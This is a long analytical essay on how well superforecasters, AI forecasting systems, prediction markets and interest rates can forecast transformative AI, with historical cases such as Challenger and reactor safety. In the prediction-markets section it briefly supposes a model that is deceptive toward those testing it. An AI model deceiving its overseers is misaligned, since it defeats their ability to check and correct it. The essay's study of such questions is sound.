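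The institute had also hoped to use the short-term scores to find out whose long-term forecasts to trust, but accurate and inaccurate participants had similar views on the risks by 2100, with correlations close to zero for every danger. We should be a little careful with this result, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and a noisy measure makes real correlations look weaker. If only 30% of the variation in the scores reflected lasting skill, and that skill had a correlation of 0.2 with people's estimates of risk, the observed correlation would be about 0.11, which is hard to tell from zero with 169 people. A strong correlation would probably have shown up, though. For now, the scores don't favour either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

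### When the forecasters are AI

AI has begun to do what superforecasters do, faster and at greater scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the two on questions generated from databases or taken from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are level with the superforecasters' median. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

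The superforecasters' side of this comparison dates from 2024, before some of the AI systems existed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that anyone can answer some of the supposedly harder questions from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the point about prices is easy to check.

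*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market price on the day forecasts were due. On questions from prediction platforms, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying that price, and none did significantly better after an adjustment for the number of tests. Without the price, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, so most of their apparent skill came from the crowd, and copying the price would have given them about 71.

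Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing. On 57 settled questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Their advantage plausibly lies between 0.002 and 0.035, so it may be tiny. Still, beating the market is better evidence that superforecasters add something than beating the public would be, because the market price already reflected other people's knowledge.

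Metaculus runs a contest between AI systems, or bots, and ten professional forecasters with strong records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The 0.26-point gap is well within chance, but the professionals beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points. Metaculus bases these points on the logarithm of the probability that forecasters gave to the actual outcome, so a 12-point loss means giving that outcome roughly 11% less probability than the professionals did.

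Combining the forecasts of ten good bots worked better than combining those of all 274. Adding the other 264 would have helped if the bots had differed only by independent noise. But bots that run on similar models and use the same news make many of the same mistakes, and the weaker ones add their own.

### Can faster reasoning help?

AI systems find information that people miss. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes working with a company whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Such information is public in principle, but a human panel would rarely look for it. De Neufville writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. The same kind of research could improve forecasts of how many chips a company will have or when a data centre will open.

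Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that a much smarter forecaster might work out from what is already known whether AGI is within easy reach, and whether cheap AI labour would replace human workers or make them more productive. Chance might then play almost no part in the answer. This is a fair challenge to the idea that, on some questions, existing information has nothing more to offer a better forecaster.

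An answer can depend on facts that nobody has recorded. Today's papers don't contain everything needed to work out the aims of a model that a company will train in three years, because those aims may depend on data and decisions that do not exist yet. Finding the factors of 8,633 is different, because the number itself is all the information needed. Better theory could narrow the possibilities for the model's aims, and AI may well produce such theory, but it would still need experiments to show which theory was right.

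So far, fast reasoning has not fixed forecasts about AI itself. AI systems were among the forecasters behind the 5% for a Millennium problem in 2026. Alexander also notes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Conditional questions are about what will happen if something else happens first, as most questions about AI policy are. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. For example, a bad economy might bring a party to power and then continue without the party being to blame.

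The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to measure this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what the change does. They can't replay real events to see what would have happened if a company had delayed a model.

### Were the misses one mistake?

Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where methods that work everywhere else seem to fail, but reports that some experts see no problem. Their view is defensible because a single surprise can make several forecasts wrong, and even careful forecasters should expect some events they consider unlikely to happen.

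How strongly the four AI results from the tournament count against the superforecasters depends on how closely the results were related. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four. In the extreme case, any advance large enough to win the gold medal would also produce the other three results. The chance of all four would then be the chance of the medal, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the factor would be less than 4. The true factor is probably somewhere between these two, so the results do count against the superforecasters, but perhaps not by much.

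This defence works best for forecasts made at the same time. But the LEAP forecasts for programming and the 5% for a Millennium problem came after the institute had published the tournament's results. If people had fully corrected for the earlier misses, their new forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low, but those for AI's abilities were mostly too low. Progress may also have sped up again in the meantime, which would be a second surprise. Todd admits that he put too little weight on that possibility and that he misread test scores early on. On the curve that such scores usually follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so small gains at the start were a sign of large ones to come.

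Superforecasters may be more useful for forecasting what people do with AI than what AI can do. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who extrapolated straight trend lines have forecast AI's abilities well but politics much less well. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents and came close on the size of the largest training run of 2024, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and armies respond, and superforecasters have a record of forecasting what those institutions do. But that record covers ordinary crises, and nobody has yet tested superforecasters on responses to AI that outperforms people.

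The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he hasn't.

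## What prediction markets add

Unlike a survey or a panel, a prediction market pays people to reveal what they know and to find out more. This seems to bring private information, some of it used illegally, into markets on AI questions that resolve soon. For questions about transformative AI, there may be nothing to learn, and a trader who is right may have no way to collect the winnings.

### How a trade moves a price

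Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and traders are offering 1,000 contracts at 20 cents, 1,000 at 22 and 1,000 at 25. A trader who has reason to think the chance is 24% buys the first two batches for $420 and expects to get back $480 on average. The cheapest contract left costs 25 cents, so this buyer stops. Other traders see the price rise but don't know why. If they think the buyer is just gambling, they sell until the price is back at 20 cents, and the information is lost. If they suspect that the buyer knows something, they raise their own estimates and the price stays up.

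The economist Friedrich Hayek described the second case in 1945, using the example of tin. If a source of tin is lost or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know which happened.

In laboratory experiments published in 1988, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested whether market prices can combine information scattered among traders. An asset's value depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, the experimenters had drawn. If it was X, they told half the traders that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z, so no trader knew the state, but their combined information was enough to identify it. Prices came close to the value under the true state when the asset paid every trader the same amount, or when traders could buy a separate contract for each state. They mostly did not when a single asset paid different traders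 different amounts, probably because a high bid could then mean either that the bidder knew something or that the asset was worth more to that bidder.

Traders may also hide what they know so that they can keep profiting from it. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that, in a standard model of trading, prices eventually reflect everything the traders jointly know even if they do this, as long as the contract is "separable". A contract is separable if, whenever the traders' combined information implies a price different from the current one, at least one trader's own information does too. The contract in the earlier two-coin example is not separable. Each person has seen one fair coin and thinks there is a 50% chance that the coins match, so at a price of 50 cents nobody trades.

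Small changes to the setup can prevent that failure, though. If each coin lands heads 60% of the time, a person who has seen heads puts the chance of a match at 60%, and one who has seen tails puts it at 40%. The first person to trade then reveals what they saw, and the other can work out whether the coins match. Organisers can also open a separate contract on each coin, which gives both people a reason to trade on what they have seen.

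### What a trader will pay to find out

A trader's reward for research is the number of contracts available multiplied by how far the trader expects the evidence to move the probability. Suppose a trader can buy or sell 40,000 contracts at about 50 cents before the price moves much. Research that settled the question would earn 50 cents per contract, or $20,000. Research that moved the probability only to 55% or 45% would earn 5 cents per contract, or $2,000.

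Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that market prices cannot reflect all information when research is costly. If they did, traders who had paid for research would do no better than those who simply read the price. They would stop paying, and prices would no longer reflect the information. Prices therefore have to be wrong enough, often enough, to cover the cost of research, and somebody has to lose money to the traders who do it. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, those losses come from random trades, which also partly hide what the informed traders are doing.

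Real markets show a similar division. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million accounts on the betting platform Polymarket, in which 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume in the 2024 election markets on Kalshi, another platform. Only the casual traders behind the other 7% tended to bet in line with the politics of their home areas.

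If no affordable research would change anyone's estimate, traders gain nothing by doing research, and the price can only reflect the prior. A market on the length of the emperor's nose, for example, would settle at the length of an ordinary nose. The deception test described earlier starts from a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and its result would move that probability by 1.3 percentage points on average. With 40,000 contracts available, a trader who ran the test could expect to make about $500, but only if somebody eventually found out whether the model was deceptive. Organisers can subsidise a market so that more contracts are available at each price. That would help with this test, but it would add no information where there is nothing to find.

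### Trades by people who seem to have known

Some events at AI companies are easy to bet on because employees know about them in advance. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet over the previous week that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them.

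Larger sums may have been at stake before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 new accounts bet $309,486, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. They were among 60 accounts that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged for suspicious bets on OpenAI events since 2023. A flag doesn't prove that an account used inside information, since some people bet on rumours and get lucky. But in February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, in the company's words, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the Wired article, adds that OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

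The largest case concerns Google's search data rather than AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Google software engineer used information from a confidential internal tool to bet on Polymarket between October and December 2025, risking about $2.75 million and making about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some of the bets were on the singer d4vd to be the year's most searched person, placed when the market odds were near zero.

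If the allegations are true, those bets pushed the price towards the right answer. A rise from 1% to 30%, for example, would have improved the price's Brier score from 0.98 to 0.49, which no survey of music fans would have done. People who defend insider trading in these markets argue that the markets exist to draw out this kind of information. *ForesightFlow* (2026) points out that easy access and trading under pseudonyms help a market gather information but also make confidential information easy to misuse.

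The case against such trades is that they drive away other traders. Suppose a trader offers both to buy and to sell a contract with a fair price of 50 cents. If one in twenty of the people who accept these offers knows the answer, the trader has to sell at 52.5 cents and buy at 47.5 to break even. If half of them know, the prices become 75 and 25 cents. Someone whose research suggests a probability of 70% can't expect to profit by buying at 75 cents, so the market loses the information that careful outsiders would have brought.

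Which effect is larger depends on how much outsiders could have known. They usually can't know much about the date of a product launch, so an insider's trade probably improves the price. But the improvement may come only days before the company's announcement, which is little use to a government that needs months to prepare. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* found that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. An employee may know that a model will come out on Thursday without knowing what models will be able to do in 2035. Companies also forbid these trades, with good reason, so much of the private evidence about AI will never affect market prices.

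### Bets that take ten years to pay

Suppose a contract on some AI event in the next ten years costs 10 cents, and a trader is sure the real chance is 5%. The trader can bet against the event by paying 90 cents for a contract that returns $1 if it does not happen. The expected payout is 95 cents, a gain of 5.6% over ten years, or about 0.5% a year. A government bond that pays 4% a year would turn the same 90 cents into $1.33, so the trader would expect to earn less by correcting the price than by buying the bond.

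To match the bond, the trader could pay at most 64 cents for the contract against the event, so the contract for the event would have to cost at least 36 cents. Someone who put the chance at 5% and wanted to bet on the event would have to wait for its price to fall to 3.4 cents. The price could stay anywhere between 3.4 and 36 cents even if every trader agreed that the chance was 5%.

| Years until the contract pays | A trader who believes 5% bets on the event below | The same trader bets against it above |
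|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 5 | 4.1 cents | 21.9 cents |
| 10 | 3.4 cents | 35.8 cents |
| 20 | 2.3 cents | 56.6 cents |

Selling early would beat the bond only if the price fell from 10 cents to 5 within about 16 months. That would require trades by other people, who have the same reason to prefer the bond. A platform could remove most of this disadvantage by paying 4% interest on the money people have staked. Even then, the trader would gain only about half a percentage point a year for taking a 5% risk of losing everything.

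Interest doesn't help when the event is a catastrophe. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a sensible buyer would pay nothing for one, whether they thought the chance of extinction was 0.01% or 50%. For smaller disasters, the more traders doubt they would be paid, the further the price falls below the probability they assign. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that the platform would pay out afterwards, would offer at most 3 cents for a contract that pays $1.

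Two people can partly get around this if the pessimist gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year, which is a good deal for a borrower who expects the world to end before repayment is due. The lender has to trust the borrower for 13 years, so such bets would be hard to run as a market among strangers.

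Unclear terms lower prices further, because traders are betting on what a judge will decide. As with the Millennium Prize questions, a price can be low because people doubt AI or because they doubt the judge. The most important questions also attract the fewest people. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that in June 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, but only 344 had forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow a weaker kind of general AI, and 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by over 30% in a year. Metaculus doesn't take bets, so tied-up money cannot explain the difference. In a real-money market with so few traders, one person with a few hundred dollars and a strong opinion could set the price.

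### Paying people before anyone knows the answer

Organisers can avoid the wait by scoring forecasts against other forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which people report probabilities one after another. After each report, the market closes with some probability, and the organisers pay all but a few participants according to how well their forecasts match the final one. If a person says p and the final forecast is q, their score is

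q log p + (1 − q) log (1 − p).

A forecaster can expect the highest score by reporting a forecast, p, equal to what they expect the last person's forecast, q, to be. The last forecast is meant to stand in for the truth because the person making it has seen more than the earlier forecasters.

The basket with a fair coin and a two-headed coin shows how honesty can be the best strategy here. A person who has seen one toss land heads believes there is a 67% chance that the coin is two-headed. For the toss that the second person will see, the first person expects heads with a five in six chance, which would lead the second person to say 80%, and tails with a one in six chance, which would lead the second person to say 0%. Weighted by these chances, the second person's average answer is 67%, so the first person does best by saying what they believe.

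Scoring forecasters against the final forecast relies on later forecasters having signals of their own and reporting them honestly. If nobody has a signal, everyone reports the prior, the final forecast matches it, and the organisers pay people for agreeing. People could also settle on another number, such as a well-known published estimate, and anyone who departed from it would lose money. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this kind of market "a bubble without a fundamental value". It describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the organisers settled it on its final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay, so their success is weak evidence of how people would behave if they knew that only prices mattered.

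Reciprocal scoring, used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, pays people for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone believes the other group is trying hard to be accurate, the best way to predict its answer may be to work out the right answer.

But reciprocal scoring gives a person with private information a reason to leave it out of their forecast. Suppose everybody starts at 5%, and one forecaster learns something that raises the probability to 20%. If the other group hasn't heard the news, its median will still be 5%, so the forecaster will score best by answering 5%. In the self-resolving market, later participants would at least see a report of 20% and could learn from it. With reciprocal scoring, separate groups that share a prior can all score perfectly without knowing anything else.

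### Interest rates as a forecast

Far more money depends on interest rates than on any bet about AI. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be very rich in twenty years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more. This is the logic of Yudkowsky's loan, applied to the whole economy. The standard formula is

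r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate and σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. The remaining term, ρ, is how much they discount the future, which includes the chance of dying. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, which the three economists use as a benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

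The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin puts it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below 31%. He concludes that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon. He also says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

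*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same three economists, shows that higher real rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada have tended to come before faster growth. This gives the link with growth some support, but the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the observations are not fully independent. There is no such record for extinction, so the evidence comes from individuals who expect shorter lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

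Interest rates are much better evidence against investors confidently expecting transformative AI than against their giving it a modest chance. If investors see a 20% chance that AI will make money worthless before a bond pays out, either by killing everyone or by making everything abundant, they should pay a fifth less for the bond. On a 30-year bond, this raises the yearly return by only about 0.7 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among everything else that moves interest rates. On a ten-year bond, it adds about 2.2 points. An 80% chance within ten years would add about 16 points, and interest rates have not risen by anything close to that.

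Low rates could also mean that investors are wrong. Chow and his co-authors estimate that in that case, there is over $1 trillion to gain in the US government bond market alone. But anyone who bets on higher rates because they expect an AI catastrophe gains only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the money. Bond traders are also well informed about inflation and government borrowing but have no special insight into what AI will do in 2045, so bond prices may reflect only the published arguments that everyone else has read.

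### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields, the returns investors get on bonds, changed around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If good news about AI made investors expect faster growth, the formula above suggests yields should rise. Instead, they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If releases had no effect, a change as large as the one between 15 trading days before a release and 15 after it would occur about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the many kinds of bonds tested. For 30 trading days before and after, the figure is 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

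The fall in yields was clear only around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier. Yields changed little around the other 13. Investors therefore seem to have reacted to news about AI, but it is hard to say what they concluded. In a simple model where everybody shares the gains, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would lower it by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe during an AI investment boom. Alternatively, investors may have concluded that each release made extreme outcomes, either disaster or abundance, less likely by about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is odd for releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier.

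Other models allow yields to fall while growth rises. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises one by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth goes from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets drops to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains in this model may go to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) used a different model, in which expecting transformative AI raises interest rates substantially. If one economist can reasonably derive both results, we can't infer the probability of transformative AI from the direction of interest rates.

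The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether the falling yields reflect pessimism about growth. It proposes that good news about AI makes US government bonds safer, because faster growth would make it easier for the government to repay its debts. But the price of insurance against a US default barely changed around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation.

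Long-term interest rates have risen since 2020, and a Reuters columnist suggests that bond investors may finally be taking AI spending into account. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested a version of this idea. They used four estimates of the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point, but the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases, so the rise must have happened on other days. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Investors might have learned about AI gradually, from company spending and their own use of the products, which this method would not detect.

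Share prices are even harder to read. A share that pays a dividend of $1 next year, growing at rate g for ever, is worth 1 / (r − g). If we replace r with the formula for the interest rate, this becomes

1 / (ρ + (σ − 1)g).

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the share is worth $100 whatever the growth rate, because higher interest rates cancel the higher dividends. With σ at 2, it is worth $33 if growth is 2% and only about $3 if growth is 30%. A fear of extinction would lower the price further. High share prices at AI companies can show that investors expect large profits over the next several years, but the same prices could be consistent with very different beliefs about what happens afterwards.

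Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern around the releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Halperin puts the average wait for a share's payments at 10 or 20 years, so a 0.1 percentage point fall in interest rates should by itself raise share prices by 1% or 2%. Share prices often move that much in an ordinary week, so thirty releases are probably too few to show whether such a rise occurred.

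## How forecasts of other unprecedented events have fared

Forecasts of transformative AI may take decades to score, but we can already check many past forecasts of wars, inventions and disasters. For several of these, we can also find out whether anyone at the time had relevant knowledge and whether the forecast used it.

### Politics over 25 years

In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, specialists' forecasts for the next year or two accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 14% for well-read people forecasting outside their field. Over longer periods, mostly three to five years, both groups' forecasts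 accounted for about 13%.

Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He had also collected some forecasts that looked 25 years ahead, which he, Karvetski and two others later scored in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The forecasts came from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

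| Forecasts for 25 years ahead | Average probability for changes that happened | Average probability for changes that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 72% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% |

Specialists and non-specialists could both tell likely changes from unlikely ones to some extent, but specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. A weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that specialists follow. In 1997, one specialist wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. The specialists were also less prone to false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong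 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

This success is based on only three countries, and India had already tested a nuclear device in 1974. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and concede they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Still, forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so the specialists might have done better with more time.

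Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average of these forecasts with a method that tries to combine the different information each person has. With enough forecasters, the second method did better at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average did slightly better at 25. The researchers suggest that people may have useful private knowledge about the next decade, but that their disagreements about the next 25 years are mostly noise.

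### Inventions and their dates

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), published by the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, collected forecasts from 82 people, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. It used the Delphi method, which stops the loudest person from dominating by having panelists answer anonymously, see the group's answers and the reasons for extreme ones, and then revise their own.

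Gordon (2016), one of the two organisers, lists 13 forecasts in *The Delphi Method* that were on target, including organ transplants, oral contraceptives and automatic translation, and five big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. We can't read this as a success rate of 13 out of 18, because Gordon picked the examples. Some were also very easy, since surgeons had transplanted a kidney in 1954 and American doctors had been prescribing the pill since 1960. Gordon also counts reliable weather forecasts as a success, but Muehlhauser considers that prediction too vague to score, because the panel never said how accurate a "reliable" forecast had to be.

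One panelist in a Delphi study expected armies to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. According to Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), the organisers were surprised that the other experts did not reject this outright. The Delphi method ensured that the panelists' views were considered fairly, but it could not add to what physicists already knew about gravity.

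In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, estimates that about 45% came true, whereas Kahn and Wiener's wording implied 90% to 95%.

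Larger studies have found very different success rates for such forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found low success rates, especially for distant events. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a high success rate for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020.

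| Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Judges called the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| 18 predictions about mental health care | Judges called the prediction right | 72% |
| Technology events with a stated year, scored by Fye and colleagues | The event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
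| 81 military technologies, scored by Kott and Perconti | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. If someone in 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2010, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a success only if the technology arrived between 2004 and 2016. Under the other rule, any arrival by 2010 would count, even one before the forecast was made. One of the 81 military forecasts, from around 1999, was that mortar rounds would be precision-guided, but the Swedish army already had such a round in the mid-1990s.

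Kott and Perconti also reworded forecasts that something might be possible as statements that it would happen, left out vague forecasts, and did not count technologies the forecasters had missed. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten obvious technologies but missed the most important weapon of the period would have scored 100%. The 18 mental health predictions were split equally between things that would happen and things that would not, which makes them a fairer test. But someone tossing a coin for each would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

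Forecasts about computers stand out for their accuracy in all three large studies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were right. Military forecasts about sensing, communications and similar uses of information scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's explanation is that computers were already clearly getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967. A panel of experts may have added little to what anyone who had seen that trend already knew.

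### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. Working engineers put the chance closer to 1 in 100 per flight.

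NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of two or more losses was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right and about one in a million if the managers' was.

The engineers had better evidence. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public during launches, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket and that special care might achieve 1 in 100. Engineers had also seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but managers overruled them. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used data from earlier flights to estimate at least a 13% chance of a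 catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, roughly the temperature that morning.

Combining the forecasts would have helped only if the organisers had chosen the right method. The mean of the engineers' 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, which is a reasonable estimate. The geometric mean, which some researchers prefer for small probabilities, is about 1 in 3,200. In a group with more managers than engineers, the median would have been 1 in 100,000.

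Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. A NASA analysis from the end of the programme put the risk at about 1 in 9 for each of the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last. Engineers in the early 1980s could not have known about every fault that later flights revealed.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Large commercial reactors had no record of such accidents, so the team worked out which pumps, valves and human actions would have to fail, estimated how often each one failed, and multiplied the probabilities.

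This method uses evidence from thousands of similar valves that have opened and closed in other plants. Its weakness is that failures may not be independent. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a flood disables all three once in 1,000 times, they fail together at least that often. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup power, and three cores melted.

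The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The study's estimate implies that one would be expected in that time. If the estimate were right, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. This is evidence against the estimate but doesn't refute it, particularly since the study covered only American designs and Chernobyl's design was very different. The managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk was much further off.

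Some people knew about the danger that led to the Three Mile Island accident, and a memo one of them wrote was more useful than another panel of reactor experts would have been. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that had designed it warned colleagues in the memo that the same mistake could uncover a core, and urged them to send operators new instructions. They had still not sent them in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

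### The first months of Covid

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia, but forecasters elsewhere had no reason to ask about it. By April 2020, the pandemic was obvious, and the hard part was judging how large it would become.

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how many people in the UK would die of Covid by the end of the year (*How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, 2021). The experts' median forecast was 30,000 and the public's was 25,000. The official count passed 30,000 in early May and reached about 75,000 by the end of the year.

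Respondents also gave ranges that they were 75% sure contained the right answer. Across four questions, 44% of the experts' ranges contained it, compared with 12% of the public's. Experts knew more about epidemics, but their main advantage was a better idea of how wrong they might be. The death toll depended on decisions that governments had not yet made and, late in the year, on a faster-spreading variant that did not exist in April.

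### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody had any experience of such an event, so a forecaster would have had no base rate to use.

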